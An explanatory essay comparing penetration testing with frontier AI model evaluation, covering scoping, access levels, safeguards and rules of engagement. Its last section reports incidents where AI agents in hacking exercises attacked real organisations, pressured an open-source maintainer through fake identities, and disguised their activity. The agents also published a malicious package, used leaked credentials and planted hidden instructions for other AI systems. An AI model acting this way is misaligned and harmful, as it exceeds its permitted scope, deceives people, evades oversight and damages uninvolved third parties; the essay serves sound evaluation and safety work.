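# What transfers from penetration testing to frontier model evaluation

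## What penetration testers do and what model evaluators do

Penetration testing, or pentesting, means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission, within an agreed period, to find weaknesses that a criminal could use and to demonstrate what they would let the criminal do. Banks, hospitals, government departments and software companies routinely buy such tests, some because they fear intruders and others because a regulation or a large customer requires it. The practice goes back about fifty years and has its own standards, qualifications and consultancies.

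Frontier model evaluation is younger and less settled than penetration testing. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Evaluators test whether a model can do things that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into networks, whether people can get harmful help from it, and whether it stays within its limits when working on its own. Developers do much of this testing before release, and since 2023 governments and independent organisations have done some too.

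The people who built model evaluation borrowed the term "red team" from security, along with hacking exercises to use as tests. They also hired a fair number of staff from the field. Practitioners disagree about how well these borrowings suit model evaluation.

### A penetration test, phase by phase

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines penetration testing as security testing in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. According to the handbook, most tests look for combinations of weaknesses, since a weakness that gives an intruder very little by itself may open a large part of the network when combined with another.

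*The Penetration Testing Execution Standard* (PTES), which a group of security practitioners began in 2009, divides the work into seven phases. Suppose a company wants to test the application where its sales staff keep customer records.

In the first phase, pre-engagement, the tester and client agree on what the test covers and when it runs, and the client gives written permission. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions* says that a test should identify business risk and should not become a contest over whether the tester can "hack" the client. It also advises testers to estimate the time from past jobs and add 20%, because part of the network may go down or a serious discovery may lead to meetings with management.

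The next stage is intelligence gathering, or reconnaissance, much of which uses public sources. If the company has advertised for an administrator of a particular operating system, it presumably runs that system. Documents on its website may contain the user names of the staff who wrote them. PTES's *Intelligence Gathering* sets three levels of effort, and the right one depends on the client. A company that only needs to satisfy a compliance rule gets a largely automated search. One with a longer-term interest in its security also gets some manual analysis and a study of the business. At the top level, meant for imitating a state-sponsored attacker, testers may spend many hours cultivating relationships on social networks.

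In threat modelling, the tester asks what an attacker would want from the company and which attackers would want it. The sales application is an example from PTES's *Threat Modeling*. The customer records are the obvious target, but the design documents show that the staff records sit on the same database server. An attacker with no interest in customers might therefore use the sales application to reach the staff records, so the tester has to put groups previously dismissed as irrelevant back on the list of possible attackers.

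Vulnerability analysis is the search for flaws. A single machine has 65,535 possible ports (numbered connection points), and scanning software can try them all, record which ones respond, and compare the responses with databases of known flaws. The results can be wrong. For example, a simple scanner that finds port 23 open will probably report telnet, an old remote-login service that sends passwords unencrypted, only because telnet normally uses that port. PTES's *Vulnerability Analysis* therefore recommends connecting to each service manually to check the automated results.

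The tester doesn't break in until the fifth phase, exploitation. For example, the sales application might pass whatever a user types in its search box straight to the database, which would let the tester type a database command instead of a customer's name. PTES's *Exploitation* favours a planned "precision strike" over trying every known attack, and says the tester should avoid setting off alarms where possible.

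In post-exploitation, testers then determine what their access is worth. According to PTES's *Post Exploitation*, a captured machine's value depends on how sensitive its data are and how useful it is for getting further into the network. On the database server, the tester might find the personnel files and a stored administrator's password that opens a dozen other machines, which is much more serious than the search box alone. Testers must also log every action, restore changed settings where they can, and destroy the data they gathered once the client accepts the report.

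The report is the last phase and what the client pays for. PTES's *Reporting* splits it into an executive summary for the people who oversee security, with an overall risk ranking and a prioritised repair plan, and a technical report that traces each attack and recommends fixes. Under PTES, the report should also identify root causes, which means naming the company process that failed and not stopping at a missing software patch.

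Real tests are less orderly than this. Scarfone and colleagues use four phases where PTES has seven, and they draw a loop from attack back to discovery because each foothold lets the tester see more of the network to explore. They also warn that a test runs real attacks against real systems and may damage or disable them, a risk that even experienced testers cannot eliminate.

A vulnerability scan is a cheaper, shallower service that amounts to the automated part of the fourth phase. It checks whether a flaw might exist, whereas a pentester confirms the flaw by exploiting it. Because scanners rely on matching stored signatures, they raise many false alarms and miss flaws that nobody has catalogued. But a company can run them often, and Scarfone and colleagues suggest regular scans with an occasional penetration test in between, perhaps once a year given the cost and the risk.

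A red-team exercise is more ambitious than a pentest. The red team imitates a particular adversary and pursues an objective, such as obtaining the personnel files, by any route that adversary would choose, including sending fraudulent emails or walking in through the front door. Most of the defenders usually don't know about the exercise, since one purpose is to see whether they notice. A red team can succeed by finding a single path to the files and taking it undetected, whereas a pentester who reports one flaw in the sales application and misses eight others has done poor work. The boundary is loose, though, and PTES counts a full red-team engagement as the most demanding kind of penetration test.

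### A model evaluation, from delivery to release decision

Model evaluation has no such agreed set of phases. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) describes a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where participants from academia, government and industry acknowledged that AI red-teaming had no established best practices. Still, most evaluations follow roughly the same order.

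A developer gives evaluators access to a model close to release, sometimes in an unfinished version. They usually work through the same kind of interface that customers use and seldom have a copy of the model. An early decision is whether to test with the safeguards on, meaning the training that makes a model refuse certain requests, the filters around it, and the checks on who may open an account. Evaluators may test the model with all of these in place, or the developer may supply a version with the filters off and the refusals trained out. CSET suggests that a test of safeguards should always include an unguarded version, so that testers can compare the two and see what the safeguards contribute.

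The evaluators also need tasks, which in hacking are often capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, where success means retrieving a hidden piece of text, or cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack practice. For example, a CTF task might use a faulty web server that holds the secret text in a protected file. The evaluators set up the server in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and connect the model to a command line through a small program that relays its commands and the results. This makes the model an agent, meaning that it uses tools and works through many steps on its own. It probes the server, writes an attack, and corrects it until it either submits the right text or runs out of its allotted time or computation.

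Scoring is automatic, since the text is either right or wrong. Evaluators run each task several times because a model's output varies even when the instructions stay the same. If the model succeeds in six attempts out of ten, they record 60% for that task. Doing this over many tasks, sorted by difficulty, gives figures like those in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In 2025, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over a tenth of the time in early 2024, and newer models do better. Other tasks, such as planning a laboratory procedure, have no hidden text to find, so a human expert or another model with a marking scheme has to grade the answer.

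Evaluators put their results in a report. The developer weighs the results, often against danger thresholds in its own safety policy, and decides whether to release the model, strengthen the safeguards first or hold the model back. It publishes some of the evidence in a system card, a document on the model's tests and risks. Outside evaluators normally cannot veto a release. The trade association techUK (2024) described AISI as an institute that is not a regulator and does not declare systems "safe" or "unsafe", but whose tests provide early warning of potential harm. AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can tailor a model to them.

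Evaluators run several kinds of test, and the same behaviour can be a good result in one and useless in another. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model can do the harmful thing at all. Evaluators prefer to run it with the safeguards off, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done it. A misuse evaluation tests whether a person could get harmful help from the model in the form customers will use. The safeguards stay on, and developers hope the model refuses. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make the model give help its safeguards should have blocked. A model may be very capable of harm but hard to misuse, or the reverse.

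Evaluators also test whether a model stays within its limits when nobody is trying to misuse it. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, and had done so more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks compromise a target through software it depends on. Such tests measure something closer to inclination than to ability, and pentests have no real counterpart, since a company's network has no inclinations. The subject has moved quickly. When the first trends report came out at the end of 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. By the autumn of 2026 AISI had posted an incident report about unsanctioned agent behaviour during its own cyber testing.

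### From tiger teams to evaluation institutes

In the early 1970s the US military began to let people with different security clearances share one large computer, and it assembled small groups of specialists, called "tiger teams", to try to break the separation between users. In 1974 two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, described how they had broken into Multics, a system whose designers had made security a priority.

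The term "red team" is older than computers. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. In the simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government during the Cold War, red stood for the Soviet Union. By their account the National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, with red teams that assessed classified systems. (They place tiger teams in the 1990s, about two decades late.)

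Commercial pentesting developed with little guidance on what customers should get for their money. NIST published its guide in September 2008. According to the PTES *FAQ*, PTES began a few months later in a discussion among testers about the value of penetration testing, "or lack of" it. About six people started the project, and nearly twenty came to the first meeting in person. They complained that businesses were buying low-quality work and that testers had no guidance on what good work required. The standard was out by December 2011, and in *Metasploit and PTES* (2011), Rapid7, the company behind the widely used attack toolkit Metasploit, welcomed a document that matched the toolkit's functions to the standard.

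A few AI companies had red teams before the current generation of chatbots, but the term spread widely only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, had hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise ever. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), that event, a partnership with the White House, consisted mainly of prompt-hacking challenges that almost anyone could attempt, and the next year's event tried to simulate a realistic model evaluation. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that called on NIST to develop rigorous standards for red-team testing of AI (Carnegie Mellon University, *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

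A security red team plays a specific adversary against a specific target. In AI, "red-teaming" came to mean almost any attempt to make a model misbehave, and CSET found people using it interchangeably with capability elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found it unclear what the practice meant or how it related to conventional red-teaming, and its subtitle raised the possibility that it was "security theater". At DEF CON in 2026, Ji and Shea-Blymyer's *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports* still described inconsistent testing and reporting, the kind of problem PTES was founded to address in penetration testing.

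Governments became involved in model evaluation at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. According to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), eleven countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, agreed there to collaborate on safety evaluations. Britain set up AISI the same month as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its current name in February 2025. Its first milestone, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, was a process for assessing the next generation of models.

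### Who evaluates frontier models now

The developers' own teams run the most tests because they get the model first and can test every version. They also write the system cards. AISI is the most prominent government evaluator. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, which published the 2008 guide to penetration testing. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025.

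Outside government, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, focuses on what agents can do unaided. It is best known for estimating the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, looks mainly for deception and for signs that a model is pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Developers also hire contractors such as Irregular, a security company formerly named Pattern Labs, which builds and runs hacking tests for them and is probably the closest equivalent to a pentest firm in this field.

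The resemblance is weaker on the client's side. A company that buys a pentest has a clear interest in learning about weaknesses in its own systems, because it will suffer if a criminal finds them first. Much of the harm a model could cause would fall on people other than its developer, such as a hospital that a stranger attacks with the model's help. That is one reason for governments to test models themselves, and AISI describes its evaluations as giving governments an empirical basis for deciding if, when and how to intervene.

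| | Penetration test | Frontier model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One organisation's systems, as they stand during the test | One version of a model, with safeguards on or off, plus the tools the evaluators give it |
| Goal | Find weaknesses and prove that an attacker could use them | Estimate what the model can do, how easily people can misuse it, and whether it stays within its limits |
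| Output | A report with ranked findings and recommended repairs | Scores and a judgement of risk, partly public in a system card |
| Client | The owner of the systems | The developer deciding on release; for public institutes, a government |

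## Setting the scope of a test

Before a penetration test starts, the testers and the client write down its scope, which lists what the testers may attack and what they must leave alone. Separate rules of engagement govern how they attack it. PTES recommends discussing these rules in their own meeting, since people tend to get muddled when they discuss targets, methods and prices all at once. Model evaluators also need a scope. They can reuse most of a pentester's items with some rewording, but they can't reuse the list of targets, and most of the other items depend on that list.

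### Scoping a penetration test

The targets are usually ranges of IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on a network) and domain names. Some clients don't want to supply them because a real attacker would have to find the network unaided. According to PTES, withholding them would make the test more realistic, but the legal risk is too high. A tester who guesses at the network's boundaries may break into a machine that belongs to a hospital or a government agency. Testers therefore check who owns each address, even when the client supplied it.

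A company often doesn't own or run every system its application depends on. The company with the sales application might rent its web server and pay another firm to run its firewall, and its own permission covers neither. *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2024), from the General Services Administration, which handles property and purchasing for the US government, by default excludes connections to third parties until the third party agrees. But if the tester may attack the website and not the hosting firm's machines that it runs on, the test will miss any weakness in those machines that gives access to the same customer records.

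The client should also say which systems are fragile, such as old machines that tend to crash, and whether testers may try to overload a service. For overload tests, PTES recommends using an identical copy of the system, separate from the one staff and customers use.

The price of a test depends largely on its scope, but not in proportion to the number of targets. In PTES's example, one customer wants a hundred addresses tested for $100,000, or $1,000 each. Another wants a test of one business-critical application at a single address. At the same rate the fee would be $1,000, but the work would be far greater than for an average address on the first job. With a hundred machines the goal may simply be to find a way in, whereas a test of a single application has to examine it thoroughly. Undercharging also hurts the client, because it gives the firm a reason to do an incomplete job.

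Start and end dates protect the firm from scope creep, the gradual addition of work that nobody priced. This often happens when a firm promises to retest the client's repairs to help win the contract. If the repairs drag on, the firm isn't paid in full until the retest is done. PTES recommends setting a deadline for retests, counted from delivery of the report, and charging an hourly rate for extra work. Extra work shouldn't start until both sides have signed for it, because an informal request for "one more server" also leaves no clear record of who gave permission.

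A scope should also state the test's goal. A shop may buy a test because the payment-card industry requires one, and reaching the card numbers satisfies that rule. PTES treats compliance as the secondary goal. The primary goal is to find what would harm the business most, such as a leak of the card numbers together with everything else the shop knows about its customers.

The last item is how much the client tells the tester. In a black-box test, which looks most like a real attack, the tester starts with no inside knowledge. In a white-box test, the tester gets the source code and full administrator access. Grey-box testing lies in between, and at GSA the tester gets a network diagram, the system's security plan, earlier scan results and an account for each type of user. GSA uses grey-box testing as its norm and allows black-box testing only with special approval, because a real attacker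 can spend months or years learning about a system and a test lasts a few weeks. The documents make up for some of the missing time.

### The same document for a model

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to first settle why they are testing a model, then define what they are measuring and acknowledge what they are leaving out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published this guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. The reason for testing affects the method. Someone who wants to know whether one prompt works better on model A or model B must use the same prompt on both, but someone who wants to know the most each model can do may need a different prompt for each.

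The scope of a test should specify the decision that the result will inform. Under their safety frameworks, developers typically assess first what the model can do and then whether the mitigations are good enough, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body. The scope should specify which of these two assessments the test serves.

**Version.** A product name doesn't identify which version of a model is being tested. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before release and later received a newer checkpoint (a version of the model saved during development). The newer checkpoint was better at hacking and became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. When an application changes, pentesters can save work by testing only the parts that changed, which GSA calls a delta test. Evaluators can't easily do the same, because further training can change any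 of a model's abilities. Those abilities can also grow when the developer has changed nothing. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the release of new agent software by somebody else among the events that could justify a new test.

**Tools and surrounding software.** A model with a command line and a browser is a different target from the same model in a chat window. The scope should list the model's tools, the instructions it receives before it starts, the program that connects it to everything else, and whether it can reach the internet. In the exercise behind its incident report, AISI gave seven models internet access over 122 runs because a capable human attacker would have it. The rules of engagement should cover what the prompt tells the model about its own limits.

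**Time, runs and computation.** Evaluators measure computation in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported results averaged over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each for the newest models it tested, but five runs of that length for some older ones. Models got further when they could use more tokens, so readers need to know the token limit to interpret a score on this range.

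PTES's warning about the $1,000 address applies here too. A thousand multiple-choice questions take little work to run and mark, while ten full attempts at a single range can use a billion tokens. The number of tasks in a scope is therefore a poor guide to how much work the test takes or how deep it goes.

Evaluators also have more reason than pentesters to expand a test after it starts. AISI described three tiers: automated tests that take a few days, tests with some manual work that take one to two weeks, and expert red-teaming that can take several weeks. A worrying result in one tier triggers the next. A pentest firm would call that scope creep unless the contract allowed for it. Evaluators should plan for it too, because a worrying result on the fourth day of a five-day window leaves no time for the next tier.

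The remaining items are the harms, the safeguards and the access. They need more than rewording.

### Scope without an inventory

A company can list the machines on its network, each with an address and an owner, though the list may be out of date. GSA can take its standard scope from a system's security plan. A general-purpose model has no such plan. It can explain a tax form, repair a program and help plan a burglary, but nobody listed these as separate functions when they built it.

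Evaluators work backwards from harm, asking who might misuse the model, what that person would want, and how skilled that person is. A pentester uses a threat model to choose among targets on an existing list, but evaluators have no such list, so they use the threat model to identify what to test. AISI calls this work risk modelling and uses it to trace how a particular ability, such as writing a certain kind of code, could lead to harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure.

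The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to comply with the AI Act, has the same structure. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They then write scenarios for each risk and design tests with those scenarios in mind. The chapter uses the term "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

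The attacker's assumed skill makes a large difference to how evaluators test a model. For a beginner, AISI suggests prompts that reflect limited experience, perhaps taken from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems. Under the European Commission's Code, evaluators must be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the attackers in the scenario. This requirement is modest if the attacker is a beginner but expensive to meet if the attacker is a state. The same model could be of little use to a beginner and of great use to a state, so a test result applies only to the kind of attacker the test covered.

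Testers still have to break a threat model down into tasks, and it is easy to choose too few kinds. AISI found that performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, the model solved 20 of 22 small, well-defined challenges at least once. On challenges that involved real software and hardware, it succeeded 39% of the time at the "hard" level and never at the "elite" level. A test limited to the small challenges would have made the model look nearly perfect at hacking.

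Even a security red team, which also starts from an adversary, attacks a particular company that knows roughly what it owns. When a client excludes a server from a pentest, everyone can see the gap, but a model evaluation's list of exclusions cannot include an ability that nobody thought of.

The European Commission's Code addresses this by requiring some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. AISI has used a version in which an expert gives the model a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and explores how far it gets. This helps, but experts' time is expensive, and each red-teaming scenario is usually tested only once. Automated tests are cheaper, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that they can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can score. A scope should therefore give the reason for each omission, so that readers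 can tell whether the evaluators considered a harm unlikely or had no good test for it.

### Bare model or finished product

GSA runs its pentests with the system's defences in place, on the live system or, if the system is new, on a pre-release copy. Model evaluators often remove a model's safeguards before testing it. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The models' cyber safeguards were off, and the institute stated that the results did not reflect what the models would do with safeguards on, as they are in public use.

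Testing the bare model is useful because safeguards are the part most likely to change. Someone may publish a jailbreak a week after release, or the developer may loosen a filter for trusted customers. Someone who steals the model can run it without the filters. A measurement of the bare model still applies in each of these cases. The limits on a public product may also prevent evaluators from running enough attempts to get a reliable figure.

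Most attackers will only use the product. If its filters stop them, a bare model's high score for dangerous capabilities overstates the present danger. The product can also be more capable than the bare model, because the developer may have given it better tools than the evaluators gave the model.

For a release decision about misuse, evaluators should test the model both with and without its safeguards, as CSET advises, and use the same checkpoint each time. The UK AI Security Institute split its work on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, this way. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the model completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts, and the institute evaluated its safeguards separately. A hospital choosing a front-desk chatbot has much less use for the result without safeguards.

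There may also be more than one product to test. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which is the model plus an interface, filters, data and a setting. One model can be part of many systems with different risks, and other companies build many of these systems. Evaluators cannot test products that customers have not built yet, but the European Commission's Code deals with part of this problem. It requires evaluators to match the tools and software that the developer plans or considers for the model, and those that the developer knows people use with similar models.

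### How much access evaluators get

Model evaluators borrowed the terms black, grey and white box from penetration testing and changed their meaning. In penetration testing, the terms mostly describe how much the client has disclosed, whereas in model evaluation they describe how much access the evaluator has to the model's internals. A "black-box" evaluator may therefore have access to a model without safeguards and a fair amount of documentation.

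*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates the two ideas and adds time as a third. It combines all three into access levels and matches these to standards in the EU Code. The match is the paper's own interpretation, since the Code does not specify what "appropriate" access is.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time | Standard in the Code |
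|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black box | Send inputs, read outputs and visible reasoning, use versions without refusal training or filters | Standing instructions, safeguards and how well they work, broad topics in the training data | At least 20 business days | Best practice (the minimum) |
| AL2, grey box | Also fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples) and see how probable it found each token | Also deployment settings and the methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
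| AL3, white box | Also inspect and change its internal state as it works | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Beyond the state of the art |

Evaluators can learn more about a model when they have deeper access to it. If they can see the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, they need fewer repeated runs to estimate how often it would behave in a given way. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts miss. White-box methods have uncovered hidden harmful behaviour in openly available models, but as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model.

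Outside evaluators have often had less than the lowest level. They usually got black-box access, limited information that they often couldn't verify, and days rather than weeks to test. They had about one week each for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. Charnock and colleagues estimate that three weeks or less is usually too short to design new tests or rerun failed ones, so evaluators often find only obvious problems. Their evidence comes from published documents, and private arrangements may give evaluators more. They also found cases of greater access, in which OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their filters, along with design details and known weaknesses.

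The European Commission's Code is more demanding. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods, and it requires developers to supply enough computation for long runs and reruns. Where appropriate, evaluators should get access to the model's visible reasoning, its internal state and the version with the fewest safeguards. After release, developers must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version of it with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip outside evaluation before release if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

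Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. In a project supported by Google, Hurel and colleagues ran workshops with evaluators, security specialists and AI companies. They describe fears of leaked trade secrets, stolen models and state-backed spies who exploit an evaluator's access. They also found no agreement on what minimum access should be. If testing takes a long time, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

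Even so, GSA's argument for grey-box testing seems stronger for models than for networks, because attackers will have months with a released model and the evaluators may have had only a week. A developer that can't give evaluators more time can still give them more information or deeper access. Charnock and colleagues think this can make up only part of the shortfall. Evaluators with a week have little time to read extra documents, and some hidden flaws are very hard to find from outside, however much the developer discloses.

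### A worked scope (invented)

Every company, model, figure and date in this example is invented. The evaluators wrote the threat model early, and several other lines follow from it. For instance, they did not ask to fine-tune the model, because the criminals they had in mind could not fine-tune it.

| Item | Agreed scope |
|---|---|
| Parties | Larkfield AI, the developer, and Quay Street Evaluations, the outside evaluator |
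| Decision | Whether Larkfield releases its model Heron 3 to paying customers on 22 February 2027 |
| Threat model | Three criminals who can run ready-made hacking tools but cannot write their own. They want to lock a regional hospital's files and demand a ransom. They have an ordinary paid account, $5,000 to spend on it and one month. |
| Version | Checkpoint heron-3-0108, frozen on 8 January. Any later checkpoint needs a new scope. |
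| Part A, bare model | Refusal training and filters off. The model attacks two simulated hospital networks of about 20 machines each, starting from one infected office computer. |
| Part B, product | The same checkpoint with every release safeguard on. Six testers with no more skill than the criminals try to get help with each stage of the attack. They may use any jailbreak they find online. |
| Tools | Part A: a command line, common attack tools and a file for notes. No internet, so the result may understate what the criminals could do. Part B: whatever customers get. |
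| Access | Interface only, with full visible reasoning. No fine-tuning, internal state or weights. Larkfield supplies the standing instructions, a list of filters and its own hacking results. |
| Budget | Part A: ten runs on each network, up to 100 million tokens a run. Part B: 40 hours per tester. |
| Dates | 11 January to 5 February 2027 (20 business days). The plan fills 16 days and leaves four for outages and reruns. Report due on 12 February. |
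| Third-party systems | None as targets. The cloud company that hosts the networks has agreed to the test in writing. |
| Left out | Unlikely for these criminals: finding unknown flaws in real software, attacks on medical equipment. No good test available: fraudulent phone calls to staff. Covered by another team: biology, and the model's own inclination to exceed its limits. |
| Changes | Extra work needs a price and both signatures. One retest of repaired safeguards, within 30 days of the report. |
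| Use of the result | If the model locks the hospital's files in two or more of the 20 runs in Part A, Larkfield treats it as capable of the harm, and release depends on Part B. If any tester in Part B gets working help with every stage, Larkfield postpones the release until the safeguards pass a retest. |

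## Rules of engagement when the thing tested can act

Rules of engagement in a penetration test bind people, but in a cyber evaluation they must also bind the model, because it carries out the attack. In the summer of 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all found that their rules had not bound the model being tested.

### The rules in a penetration test

The rules of engagement for the company with the sales application would probably begin with techniques. Testers may attack the database and send fraudulent emails to staff, for example, but they may not overload a server or follow an employee through a locked door. The rules also set the testing hours. Some clients want testing at night, when a crash disturbs nobody, and others prefer office hours, when somebody is there to restart the machine. Each side names a contact whom the other can phone at any time. The rules might also allow testers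 to copy at most three personnel records, in encrypted form, as proof of access.

Scarfone and colleagues also recommend that the two sides agree in advance on what would halt a test, such as damage to the network or signs that a real intruder is already inside, and on how the test would resume.

Rules of engagement can fit in a few pages because penetration testers bring so much knowledge of their own. No client thinks to forbid them from using several invented people to pester a stranger into accepting malicious software. If testers find a password for the web-hosting firm's own systems, they know that the firm is a separate business that hasn't agreed to the test and that using the password could be a crime, so they leave it alone and phone their contact.

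In a cyber evaluation, the model is both the thing under test and the attacker, and the practice network is only a target. The evaluators and the developer can sign the usual rules of engagement, but the document binds only the people who signed it, and the model never sees it. A rule can affect the model only as an instruction in its prompt or a barrier in the network around it.

AISI's prompt in July 2026 contained few rules of engagement. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reprints its standing instructions. AISI told the model that it was a cybersecurity expert in a CTF competition, gave it a machine with the standard attack tools, and let it install more. The advice included "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work", and several lines explained how to format the answer. The instructions didn't forbid any technique or name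 anyone to contact, and the only way they gave to end the task was to submit an answer. The challenge itself came with a few exclusions, but according to the model's own summary of the task, these were all machines within the exercise. A human tester would have assumed that everything outside the exercise was off limits too.

### AISI's incident of July 2026

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the evaluation compared a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block help with hacking, and had given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, of which Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 over its 43 runs, most as part of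 one long effort by a single agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

The long effort was an attempted supply-chain attack. The agent picked a public open-source project unrelated to the exercise and tried to get malicious code into it. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several fake identities it had created to press one of them to approve the change. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems. One agent left public notes offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found the notes and reused its accounts.

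The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public was suspicious of it and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful. OpenAI says that in the GPT-5.6 Sol run, a server with attack code was open to the public internet, but that the setup did not work and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

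AISI had no monitor built to watch the agents as they worked. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. The first unsanctioned action had occurred three days before the alert.

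The agents left the exercise through the internet connection AISI had given them, and none broke out of its sandbox. AISI gives several reasons for this behaviour. Errors in some task prompts led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without leaving the exercise. In other runs it had everything it needed for the intended solution and went outside anyway, so the errors are only part of the explanation. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed these instructions. AISI had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and had been slow to reconsider. It had some warning, since its own post of 21 July, a week before the alert, reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

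### Anthropic's four incidents

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, but Anthropic's models had it by mistake, after their prompts had told them they had none. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, all in hacking exercises from the same contractor, whose misconfigured environment left internet access open. None of the prompts named the systems in scope or limited where the model could look for the hidden text. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and found the fourth in August among transcripts the scan had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

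One exercise given to Claude Opus 4.7 featured a fictional company with a chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, the model searched more widely and found a real company with nearly the same name. It described the website as real in its written reasoning but attacked it anyway, downloading users' email addresses, reading their data and deleting an account. The same company was attacked in four separate runs of the exercise. Pentesters check who owns an address before they attack it, and a similar check on the fictional name would have turned up the real company.

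In two other cases the exercise broke down and the model had no good way to stop. In one, an internal research model was still working when its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It went looking for the machine and reached the internet. It used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then broke into some neighbouring machines that belonged to unrelated organisations, thinking they were targets meant for other competitors. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

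An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target by creating an address conflict with another machine. It recognised that it could no longer finish and tried to end the task with a command, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the command from working. The model tried to end the task seven more times during the run, whereas a human tester would have phoned the contact and stopped work. The model also got into a third party's machine, changed settings there and read one person's personal information.

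Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, on the assumption that its fictional target would install it. Publishing the package took well over a thousand actions, including a search for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One leaked its credentials during the scan, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

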